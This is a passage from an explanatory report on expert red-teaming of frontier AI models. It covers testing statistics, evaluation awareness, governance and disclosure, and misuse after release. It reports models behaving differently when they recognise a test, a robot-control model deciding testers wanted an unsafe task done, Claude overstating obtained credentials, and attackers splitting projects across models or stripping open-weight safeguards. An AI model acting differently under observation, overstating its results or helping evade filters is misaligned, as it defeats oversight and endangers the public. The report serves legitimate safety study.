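A weakness that appears in 0.5% of attempts falls below that limit. The testers would have had about a 13.5% chance of missing it (0.995⁴⁰⁰). After release, the chance that it would appear at least once in another 1,000 attempts is about 99.3% (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰). Those attempts could come from one persistent attacker or from 1,000 people who each try once.

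The 400 attempts are unlikely to be independent. Testers have favourite ideas, and when one fails, its close relatives will probably fail too. Kaur describes a standard correction. If each tester makes *m* attempts, and the results of any two attempts by the same tester have a correlation of *ρ*, then:

*effective number of attempts = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ]*

With 40 attempts per tester and a correlation of 0.2, the divisor is 8.8. The 400 attempts then count as about 45 independent attempts, and the upper limit rises to about 6.6%.

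Kaur warns that using the effective number in the formula for the limit is only a rough shortcut, and recommends modelling the similarity between attempts directly. One such model, the beta-binomial, gives each tester a different chance of success. In this example it gives a limit of about 3% on the average rate. Both this limit and the one from the shortcut are several times higher than 0.75%, so a developer who reported 400 independent attempts would be claiming far too much.

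Experts usually adapt each attempt to what they learned from the previous one. Kaur argues that a campaign of such attempts counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains. The ten testers would then have run ten trials, and the upper limit on the chance that a whole campaign succeeds would be 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%. For a developer assessing the risk from a determined attacker, this is more relevant than the success rate of a single prompt.

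### Why these limits are still generous

All these formulas assume that the testers' attempts are a random sample of the attempts attackers will make, but neither group chooses at random. Testers draw on their briefing, their training and what worked on earlier models. Attackers use whatever they think will work, and once one of them publishes a successful method, others can copy it. A method that testers tried once in 1,000 attempts, or never, could then account for most of the attackers' attempts.

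More attempts of the same kind would not solve this problem. Kaur points out that a clean result on one set of prompts puts no limit on the harm rate in another without evidence that the two are alike. Kaur compared the prompts in two public benchmarks with 9,089 real requests to chatbots. The benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real requests. But the real requests came from ordinary use, so the comparison does not show how closely the benchmarks resemble attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of attacks that would make that comparison possible.

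Even when expert testers have better access than most attackers, as UK AISI did with OpenAI's safeguards, their results do not show whether a method that none of them thought of would work.

Some attackers may wait until testing is over. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) considers an attacker who tampers with a robot or software agent only after it has been certified. If nobody can revoke the certificate, a stricter statistical test before certification does not help, because there is nothing unusual for it to detect.

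### Failures that come from the testers

Testers can miss a capability that a model has because their elicitation is weak. To check for this, Kaur recommends a positive control, in which testers use the same procedure on a reference model known to have the capability. If they don't find it there either, their failure to find it in the new model is only weak evidence that it is absent.

Testers also need to know how often the procedure would succeed against a model with an acceptable level of risk. Suppose it works on 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. A single failed campaign is nine times as likely with an acceptable model as with a dangerous one. Kaur calculates that a benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts with no harmful responses to give equally strong evidence that a developer had halved a harm rate of 0.1%. If the red-team procedure instead worked on 85% of acceptable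 models, a failed campaign would be only 1.5 times as likely with an acceptable model as with a dangerous one.

Kaur made up these rates for illustration, but they make a good case for using experts. A few campaigns by people who can reliably tell a dangerous model from an acceptable one may be worth more than thousands of routine prompts. According to Kaur, AI developers often build suitable reference models but almost never report how often their testers succeed on them.

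An attempt may also look like a failure because nobody recognised the dangerous answer. In the invented example, if testers notice only 60% of dangerous answers, a weakness with a true rate of 0.5% has an apparent rate of 0.3%. Testers making 400 independent attempts would then miss it 30% of the time instead of 13.5%. Ahmad and colleagues expect outputs to become harder to judge as models improve, so testers may miss a larger share of dangerous answers.

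Replacing experts with cheaper raters would make this worse. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that raters gave very different harm scores, with swings of 100 points, to requests that had the same dangerous meaning but different wording. People who cannot judge the technical content may be reacting to how alarming the wording sounds.

### When experts disagree

Experts can agree closely when the task is well defined. For *FUSE*, three specialists in chemical and biological safety independently scored 50 transcripts for how well a model had defended against misuse, and 50 responses for how harmful they were. Their agreement was 0.91 for defence and 0.85 for harm, where 1 is perfect agreement. An automated judge ranked the items in a broadly similar order, but its scores were about 24 points higher for defence and 18 for harm. Its error on defence was largest in the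 cases that the experts considered most severe. A developer that replaced the experts with this judge could therefore overestimate its safeguards, especially in those cases.

Specialists in another field agreed much less. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated AI responses about mental health, and their agreement was below 0.40 on every measure. They disagreed most about the highest-stakes items. The differences were systematic and partly reflected different views of what an AI model should do for someone in distress. Adding raters would not resolve that kind of disagreement.

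Biosecurity tests involve both kinds of question. Two virologists will probably agree on whether a protocol contains an error, which is a technical question. How much the protocol would help an attacker is partly a forecast, and Vaccaro and colleagues cite a Nuclear Threat Initiative report that found that experts differed widely on the size of the biological risk from AI. If three experts rate an answer 9, 2 and 2 for danger, reporting only the average of 4.3 would hide the most useful result, which is the disagreement. The first expert may have misread the answer or may have spotted something the others missed, and the developer needs to find out which.

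Agreement between raters can also depend on which model they are rating. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) found that agreement ranged from 0.53 for responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 0.82 for those from GPT-4o, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Raters disagreed most often about whether a response was a refusal or a harmless reply. Both models are now old, but the same problem could affect any comparison in which one model's refusals are harder to recognise than another's.

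### When a model recognises a test

If a model behaves differently in tests, more attempts will not correct the result. Suppose it gives dangerous help in 0.1% of test conversations and 2% of real ones. A million attempts would give testers a very precise estimate of the wrong rate. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, define the gap as:

*evaluation differential = rate in tests − rate in real use*

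Frontier models can often recognise a test. When asked to sort transcripts into tests and real use, they do much better than chance, according to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026). Vishwarupe and colleagues cite research in which Anthropic examined a model's internal activity and found signs of test recognition in about 26% of the problems in a software benchmark and 16% of a test of destructive coding, but in fewer than 1% of real conversations.

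Models do not always write down their suspicion that they are being tested. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 seldom expressed certainty that it was in a safety test. Testers who read only a model's reasoning may therefore underestimate how often it recognises a test.

It is less clear how much recognizing a test changes what models do. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews studies with mixed results. One found that open-weight models (those anyone can download) behaved much the same whether or not they mentioned being tested. Another found that recognizing a test made the model Kimi K2.5 refuse more often on a safety benchmark. In a third, models trained on descriptions of how evaluations work scored as safer without mentioning a test.

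One explanation for the mixed results is that a model's response depends on the test's apparent purpose. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026), Qwen3-32B, a small open-weight model, complied with harmful requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning suggested a test of its abilities than when it suggested a test of its safety. An experiment that directly manipulated the model's belief about the test's purpose also changed how often it complied, by about 22 points in the main comparison.

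*SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots, includes newer models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others. But suspicion did not seem to affect the outcome consistently. In one episode, a model considered that refusing might be the right response to a simulated test, then decided that the testers probably wanted the task done, and did it.

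For misuse, the gap between tests and real use may be smaller than these results suggest. Someone seeking forbidden help often writes requests like a red-teamer's, so a model that responds cautiously to red-teamers may respond cautiously to that person too. The gap is probably larger for an attacker whose requests look like ordinary work.

Vishwarupe and colleagues explain which conclusions still hold when a model behaves differently in tests than in real use. If a model gave dangerous help in a test, it can give that help, whatever it believed about its situation. An estimate of how often it would do so in real use becomes much less certain, and a claim that the rate is below some limit may even be false. In their invented example, a model schemes (secretly pursues aims of its own) in 5% of tests, below a limit of 10%. If the rate is 20 points higher in real use, the model schemes 25% of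 the time and fails.

### Success rates that cannot be compared

Researchers often report an attack success rate, the share of goals that an attacker achieved. Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft argue that comparing two of these rates makes sense only if they measure the same kind of quantity and do so accurately. Published comparisons often fail to meet one of these conditions.

One study of the older model Llama 2 reported success rates of 89% for a new attack method and 31% for an established one. For each request, the new method was judged on the best of 392 responses, while the established one was judged on a single response. If each response has a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 will be harmful about 98% of the time. The new method may well be better, but these figures do not show that it is.

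The requests may also differ in how harmful they are. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at ten political requests that another study had treated as forbidden under OpenAI's rules. Only one clearly broke the rules, seven were borderline and two were harmless, but the success rate would be 100% if a model answered all ten.

Errors by the judge, whether a person or a program, can make equally safe models look different. The rate it reports will on average be:

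*measured rate = true rate × share of successes it catches + (1 − true rate) × share of failures it wrongly counts as successes*

Suppose attacks succeed half the time against each of two models, and the judge classifies 80% of the responses from each model correctly. For the first model, it correctly identifies 90% of the successful attacks but also counts 30% of the failed ones as successes, giving a measured success rate of 60%. For the second, it counts 76% of the successful attacks and 16% of the failed ones as successes, giving a rate of 46%. The first model looks less safe, but the difference comes entirely from the judge's errors. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the judge's error rates separately for each model.

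Even a simple count can be ambiguous. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's report that 4 of 328 test prompts had produced a harmful response from Claude 2, a 2023 model. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but did not report how many of those were harmful. Readers can work out the rate per prompt (1.2%) but not the rate per response, which is closer to what users experience.

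Expert campaigns are even harder to compare. FAR.AI found three partial weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent and UK AISI found seven universal attacks, but these counts do not show which team was better, because the teams had different amounts of time and access and counted different things.

### What a good test can support

A clean result can still support a limited claim if the developer used skilled testers, recorded their effort, worked from a clear threat model and published enough detail for others to check the claim. Kaur proposes a reporting template that includes the threat model, what counts as one trial, the exact number of trials and successes, the results of the positive control and the upper limit. In nine public documents from frontier developers, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with the exact numbers of both trials and successes.

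*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, also covers how developers decide what score should cause concern. In one illustrative example, eight biosecurity experts agree on these thresholds over three rounds of consultation. If a developer sets the thresholds before testing, it cannot adjust them later to suit the result.

A full claim about a model's safeguards might read like this (the test and all its figures are invented):

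> The threat model is a person with a biology degree who works alone, has no inside knowledge of the safeguards and wants correct answers to 20 forbidden questions. Ten outside virologists with training in jailbreaking each ran a separate 40-hour campaign against the release version of the model. Refusals and filters were on, and account bans were off. We decided in advance to count a campaign as successful if it obtained correct answers to at least 15 questions. Two other experts judged the answers without knowing which model had produced them. No campaign succeeded. Ten similar testers, with the same time and instructions, succeeded in nine of ten campaigns against a reference model with weak safeguards. If the campaigns were independent, the 95% upper limit on the success rate of such a campaign against the release version is 26%. This limit applies only to attackers whose skills and methods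 resemble those of our testers. It does not cover teams, longer campaigns, other subjects or later versions of the model. We do not know whether the model detected that it was being tested or whether that affected its answers.

This claim is more informative than a statement that experts found no serious problems, because the results on the reference model show that the testers were capable of succeeding. Nine successes in ten attempts could be partly luck, but even if the true success rate against the reference model were only 61%, the lower end of the plausible range, the chance of ten failures in a row would be less than 1 in 10,000. The release version is therefore almost certainly harder to break than the reference model under these conditions.

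An upper limit of 26% may still be far too high when a single success could contribute to a catastrophe. To bring it below 5%, the developer would need 59 campaigns without a success. At 40 hours each, that is 2,360 hours of expert work on one threat model, about a quarter of the time OpenAI reported for all outside testing of GPT-5.

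## How findings affect release, and what the public learns

Outside experts can show that a model is dangerous, but the developer decides what to do about it. Mostly in private, its staff check the finding against company policy and its managers decide whether the model is safe enough to release.

### From a report to a decision

OpenAI's testers usually rate the severity of their own findings, but the company's staff decide whether a finding breaks a rule. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that testers and staff may have different expectations of what counts as safe. With ChatGPT Agent, at least 94 submissions that biology specialists considered unsafe fell below the company's thresholds.

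The findings then become part of the evidence about the whole model. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, which it updated in April 2025, OpenAI does not release a model with High capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. The decision has several stages:

1. Staff summarise the test results in a Capabilities Report and the planned protections in a Safeguards Report.
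2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI's own safety leaders, reviews the evidence. It can recommend release, further evaluation or stronger protections.
3. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and can do so without the group.
4. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

OpenAI has changed parts of this process since its agents attacked Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company began rewriting the framework in August. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, says a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, so its involvement does not seem automatic.

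According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic gave the main decision-making role to its chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. The two shared their decisions with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board. Anthropic has since replaced the policy the paper examined. Neither company's procedure, as the paper describes it, gives outside testers a vote.

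The phrase "sufficiently minimized" leaves a lot to judgement. Stelling and colleagues checked the safety frameworks of 12 developers for measurable safeguard standards, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. No framework scored above 10% on this criterion.

Suppose a developer promised not to release a model if more than 5% of expert campaigns could break its safeguards. If outside testers then succeeded in three of ten campaigns, this would be strong evidence that the model exceeded the limit, because testers would succeed that often against a model at the 5% limit only about 1% of the time. Without such a promise, the developer can decide that three successes are acceptable, and outsiders cannot show that it broke its own rule.

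### Who can delay a release

Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that the committee had twice formally asked the company to delay a release, and that its requests for more information had held up a model at other times. He said the company had not resisted. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigns for stronger nonprofit control of OpenAI, quotes this testimony but points out that the public doesn't know when or why the committee intervened. Outside findings may or may not have prompted the two formal requests.

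The coalition also doubts that the committee has enough resources or independence. The committee's members serve part-time, and the coalition found no public evidence that they have their own staff. As of September 2026, Kolter was the only director of OpenAI's nonprofit who did not also sit on the board of the company he was supposed to oversee.

A tester who disagrees with a release can do little except raise the matter privately, refuse to endorse the developer's conclusion or try to publish. Publishing often requires the developer's permission. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its report. METR disclosed this at the top of the report so readers could take it into account, but they couldn't know whether OpenAI had asked for changes.

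Stelling and colleagues checked whether any developer's framework promised to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. All 12 developers scored 0%. A tester in a dispute could therefore not point to a promise in the framework, though the scores don't prove that any developer has suppressed a report. Governments may also restrict their own testers, as the administration did when it told CAISI to stop publishing assessments.

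### A finding that changed a product

CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent is one of the clearest cases of an outside finding leading to a change. The team reported an attack that could take over a user's session, and OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day. TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI* repeats the claim, but its source is OpenAI, so it is not independent confirmation.

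It is still plausible that the report caused the repair, because CAISI had identified particular flaws and OpenAI would have been unlikely to fix the same ones by chance within a day. CAISI could settle whether the repair worked by publishing the results of a retest.

The effects of UK AISI's reports on OpenAI's biology safeguards are harder to trace. OpenAI was also testing and improving the safeguards itself that summer, and only OpenAI has linked particular changes to UK AISI's findings. The same is true of an older case, in which Ahmad and colleagues say that OpenAI strengthened its DALL-E image generator before release because outside testers had found a gap in its protections.

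There is less evidence that outside findings have changed a release date. OpenAI says it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. The decision shows that a developer will sometimes delay a valuable product, but OpenAI did not credit outside testers in its explanation.

### The charge of "security theater"

Feffer and colleagues asked in their 2024 paper whether red-teaming was a silver bullet or "security theater", a term for measures that make people feel safer without protecting them much. They accepted that companies might use red-teaming effectively in private, but objected to presenting a vaguely defined exercise as the answer to every risk. Friedler and co-authors at Data & Society, a research institute, made a related argument in *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms*, a policy brief about using red-teaming for accountability.

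Ahmad and colleagues, writing for OpenAI, cite both works and concede an important part of the argument. They write that red-teaming needs "externally specified thresholds and practices for accountability of discovered risks". In other words, someone other than the developer should decide in advance which results are unacceptable, and the developer should have to answer for what testers find.

OpenAI's framework falls short of this because the company writes the thresholds, can revise them, and decides whether a model has crossed them. Stelling and colleagues point out that the OpenAI and Anthropic frameworks they examined let each company take its competitors' behaviour into account. If a rival released an equally dangerous model with weaker protections, Anthropic could reason that its own model would add little risk and might lower its safeguards. The company could then respond differently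 to two identical red-team results because a competitor had acted in between.

Developers have good reason to keep some findings secret, because a little-known jailbreak or a worked example of dangerous biological advice could help malicious users. No system of accountability should require developers to publish either.

But this argument covers only part of what testers produce. Ahmad and colleagues list information that a developer could release:

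- which versions of the model the testers examined, and when
- which subjects they covered
- the testers' backgrounds
- selected examples that influenced the company's decisions.

A developer could usually publish the first three, along with the number of hours and attempts, without helping an attacker. It could also state how many serious findings remained unresolved at release, though it might have to withhold what they were about.

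Even a short summary can be informative. When UK AISI stated that its experts needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, the public learned that the safeguards had a serious weakness, but not how to exploit it. However, whoever writes a summary chooses what to include. If testers find five serious problems and the developer describes only the two it has fixed, the system card will mislead readers even if every sentence in it is true.

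The criticism therefore applies more to how developers use the results than to the tests themselves. CAISI found a working attack, and its report apparently protected customers. But when a developer says only that "external experts tested the model", without describing the experts' effort, their findings or its own response, readers get little more than reassurance.

### What developers disclose and promise

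In 2025 OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it included outside testers' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", which leaves OpenAI to decide what is relevant. The system card for ChatGPT Agent contains unusually detailed results, including the number of submissions and how many exceeded the company's thresholds. Anthropic's 2025 account of its work with the government institutes is less detailed. xAI had promised in its framework to share evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card and published one later.

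The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, partly for its transparency. OpenAI came first for risk assessment, partly because it used a broader set of evaluations and worked with a range of outside testers. The index gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and the French developer Mistral. These grades cover much more than expert red-teaming, so they are only a rough guide to how well each company reports it.

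In a more specific assessment published in December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a research organisation, scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored 34% overall and OpenAI 33%, while the median was 18%. The table gives their scores for commitments related to outside testing.

| Commitment in the framework | Anthropic | OpenAI | Best of the other ten |
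|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders verify that safeguards against misuse are sufficient | 10% | 25% | 25% |
| Outsiders repeat capability evaluations | 50% | 25% | 25% or less |
| Outsiders repeat tests of safeguards | 50% | 25% | 10% or less |
| Outsiders audit or review the company's practices | 75% | 50% | 90% |
| The company does not interfere with outside findings | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The scores for audits are the highest, but Anthropic's auditors were to check only whether the company had followed its procedures, not whether the procedures worked. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 90% for promising annual outside audits. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework.

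Red-teaming also had little formal influence on how companies think about risk. No developer scored above 10% for committing to use red-team findings to update its risk models, the accounts of how harm could happen, or for using open-ended red-teaming to look for new kinds of risk. An expert who found an unexpected route to harm therefore could not rely on a developer's framework to ensure that it was added to the risk models.

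These scores measure written promises. OpenAI, for example, has let UK AISI repeatedly attack its safeguards, which is much more than its 25% scores would suggest. A company could also score well by promising audits and then choosing weak auditors. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge both problems and argue that, without independent audits, outsiders cannot tell whether a company does more or less than it promises.

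### Which rules require outside testing

The European Union has gone furthest towards requiring outside evaluation. Its AI Act imposes legal duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, and developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria. The code also calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access, information and time.

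Charnock and colleagues explain that "appropriate" can mean best practice, the state of the art or a more innovative process, but the code does not specify exactly when each standard applies. A developer and an evaluator could therefore both cite the code while disagreeing about whether a helpful-only model was necessary. Developers can decline to sign the code, but they must then meet the Act's requirements in another way.

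California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, and a company that breaks its own framework can face a fine of up to $1 million per violation. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. Because the penalties depend on what a company has promised, the law may give companies a reason to promise less.

OpenAI has two frameworks that differ on outside testing. According to the coalition Not For Private Gain, the Preparedness Framework commits the company to working with third parties on evaluations and safeguard testing. The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May 2026 to address the California law and the EU code, says only that the company "may solicit and obtain input". OpenAI could drop outside testing without breaking that clause. The coalition argues that this second framework is the one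 that exposes OpenAI to penalties.

OpenAI (2026) calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and says it includes practices beyond current legal requirements. That reasonably explains why there are two documents, but it also means that OpenAI's stronger commitment to outside testing is voluntary.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary too. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. OpenAI says it agreed under the accord to independent assessments of its safety controls. An auditor could assess those controls without asking a virologist or a nuclear specialist to test the model. Developers also take part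 voluntarily in the US government's classified testing.

### Evaluators inside OpenAI

On 12 September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. Anthropic had just made a similar pledge. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will do:

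- Apollo Research will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards.
- Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after the main stage of training.
- Goodfire will analyse models' internal calculations during training to help find and correct unwanted behaviour.

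Apollo has published the most informative terms. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes Apollo's plan to place six people at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any cuts affect its conclusions.

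Apollo can publish what its team learns from OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. These terms address the problem for which all 12 frameworks scored zero, but OpenAI could still remove the evidence that readers would need to check Apollo's conclusions.

The new arrangement allows much more time than the investigation of the Hugging Face attack did. If Apollo's six people work full-time for four months, they will have roughly 500 person-days. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI for the earlier investigation, or 18 person-days on site. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly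 worse than human researchers'.

Critics say the access still falls short of Altman's promise. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, reports that the company can often approve the members of an assessor's team and choose which of its employees the team may interview. OpenAI itself acknowledges that METR's assessment will be narrower than METR had proposed.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, raised similar concerns in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said only two of the four organisations seemed able to speak to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. Employees can tell an assessor about problems that official documents leave out, so limiting interviews to approved employees could keep assessors from learning about those problems.

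OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can also ask to speak to people not on the approved list. The reports should show how often OpenAI agrees to these requests, if the assessors are free to publish it.

The four assignments concern what models might do against their developers' wishes and whether the developers would detect it, not whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, acquire nuclear material or break into a company's network. OpenAI would need different people to test for misuse in the same way, but it could offer them the terms it gave Apollo. A virologist who could publish an unfavourable finding and explain what the company had removed would be more independent than one who needed OpenAI's approval for the whole report.

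## Why a tested model can still be misused

Outside experts test one version of a model for a limited time, through accounts the developer gives them. People can misuse the model months later, using a changed version of the product or a copy the developer no longer controls.

### Changes after the test

A developer may release a well-tested model and later connect it to a web browser, a company's files or other software. Each connection can give the model abilities that the testers never saw. Web search, for example, helped ChatGPT Agent find and combine sources, the skill that worried SecureBio's testers.

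Many developers also let customers fine-tune a closed model (one that runs only on the company's servers), which means training it further on their own data. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which fine-tuning weakened the safeguards of a closed model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and of Llama 2, which anyone could download. Both models are long out of date, and developers may now screen customers' data more carefully. Even so, good test results for the standard model are no evidence about a version that a customer has retrained.

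Calling the experts back after every update would be slow and expensive. A developer could instead rerun known jailbreaks automatically each time, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra, and bring the experts back when the product gains a new tool or customers gain a new way to alter it.

### Attackers who share methods and keep trying

Twelve people who each try to misuse a model for ten hours a week will spend about 6,200 hours on it in a year. By comparison, OpenAI reported more than 9,000 hours of outside work on GPT-5 across all subjects.

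Some attackers already work together. DW describes research by Yuri Neves and Emily Klein of Moonshot, an organisation that fights online threats (not the AI developer Moonshot AI). They found supporters of extremist groups sharing prompts, planning together how to get the answers they wanted and splitting the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. *«Απλώς ρώτα το Grok»* ("Just ask Grok"), from the Greek outlet Dnews, cites an Al Jazeera report about a forum where supporters of Islamic State coached one another on using AI and getting round its restrictions.

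Sharing methods on a forum lowers the skill each attacker needs, because only one member has to find a method that works. It also makes the method easier for outsiders to discover. Researchers from Tech Against Terrorism had infiltrated one such forum, and a developer who learns of a shared method can block it and look for the accounts that used it. Red teams could imitate these groups more closely by having several testers pool their notes and return every month, rather than having experts each work alone for a few hours.

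### Harmless-looking pieces and several models

Many safeguard tests check whether a model answers forbidden questions. Someone with a harmful project can break it into smaller requests that would look normal coming from a student or a network administrator. A filter that checks one conversation at a time may not flag any of them. The person can also spread the requests across models from different companies, so that no developer sees the whole project.

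Models differ in what they refuse. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* compares 52 models from ten developers, some dating back to 2022. On biology requests that SecureBio thinks models should refuse for the general public, refusal rates differed by more than 90 percentage points. Suppose three models refuse 95%, 80% and 20% of a set of dangerous requests. Someone who tries all three will find one that doesn't refuse for at least 80% of the requests, and for about 85% if the refusals are independent. Strengthening the safeguards on the most cautious model would hardly change this, though the least cautious model may also be the least knowledgeable.

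An attacker who splits up a project must know how to divide it, recognise wrong answers and put the pieces together. Novices usually lack these skills, so the danger is greater from trained people and organised groups.

Testers can look for this weakness by giving a red team a complete project, with a harmless stand-in for the dangerous goal, and counting any finished project as a failure of the safeguards. They also need a comparison group that uses ordinary search engines, because a textbook may answer many of the harmless-looking questions. A company that tests only its own model can't reproduce a project that uses three different models. UK AISI and CAISI are better placed to do so because they have access to models from several developers.

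### Verified users who turn hostile

Some developers and researchers want to give verified users help that the public cannot get. An identity check can establish who someone is and where they work, but not what they will do later or whether someone has stolen their account. The people most likely to pass the check may also be the most dangerous if they turn hostile. The ChatGPT Agent panel expected people who already had laboratory experience to benefit most.

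Red-teamers can test the response to a hostile insider by working from a verified account with relaxed filters and measuring how soon the developer's monitoring detects them. This wouldn't help the developer identify such an insider in advance.

### Open weights and stolen copies

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that store what the model learned in training. Anyone can then run the model on their own computers, and the developer cannot filter its answers, watch for misuse or ban the user. A thief who copied a closed model's weights could use it just as freely. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that malicious users can also train away an open model's refusals, and might study the model to find weaknesses in similar closed models. Determined attackers have the skill and motive to do this, though many people do not.

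Steph Guerra, a molecular biologist who leads work on AI and biotechnology at RAND, tested several open-weight models with a team in 2026. In an interview with RAND, she said their capabilities were "quite comparable" to those of frontier models and that removing their safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost". She thought many capable actors could do this. She did not name the models or give a cost.

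Guerra also cautioned that getting information from a model is only a small step towards an attack. Someone would still have to obtain materials, design, make and test a biological agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. Nobody can safely test that whole path, so her team relies on partial measurements. Her results are therefore strong evidence that refusals in an open-weight model will not stop a capable user who wants to remove them, but much weaker evidence about how many such users could carry out an attack. In Hong and colleagues' trial, novices often failed at laboratory work even with good instructions.

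Testing an open-weight model only in its original form is inadequate. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for tests of what a model can do after malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI ran such a test before releasing gpt-oss, and *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. The researchers trained one version of the model on biological threat tasks with web browsing and another on capture-the-flag challenges, then compared both with other open and closed models.

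*Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of the evaluation standards the paper proposes, and most met none.

These tests matter most before release, because the developer cannot recall the weights afterwards. Even a careful test covers only the tools and training methods available at the time, and an attacker can use better ones on the same model a year later.

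If a test reveals a danger, the developer can keep the weights private or try to build a model that lacks the dangerous knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) explores the second approach by filtering material related to biological threats out of the training data, which took less than 1% of the computation used for training. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites research in which filtering made a model more than ten times as resistant to relearning such material as safeguards added after training did. But according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), fine-tuning can partly restore what filtering removed. Another technique, weight locking, makes fine-tuning less effective, but informed attackers still recovered some of the restricted abilities. Such methods can make tampering harder, but developers need experts to keep trying to break the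 protections.

### The espionage campaign against about 30 organisations

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its coding tool, to break into computer networks. Its November 2025 report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved major steps such as moving from exploration to attack.

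These facts come from Anthropic's own investigation, and the company did not publish technical evidence that would let outsiders check the attribution or the estimate. Anthropic also reported that Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords or other credentials that didn't work, or presented public information as a discovery, so the attackers had to check its results.

Anthropic does not name the model version or describe its tests before release. It knew the danger was growing because its evaluations had shown cyber capabilities doubling in six months. US CAISI and UK AISI had tested Anthropic's filters on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, but Anthropic does not report whether outside testers had tried an intrusion like this one.

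Anthropic would probably have learned little from more capability probing. A safeguard test built around a complete intrusion might have been more useful, since the attackers had divided the work into technical tasks that each looked legitimate. After the campaign, Anthropic improved its cyber classifiers and began prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks early. A red team's report could have prompted the same work sooner. But a well-funded group could have searched for another method or moved to another company's model, so better red-teaming would more likely have delayed or exposed the campaign than prevented it.

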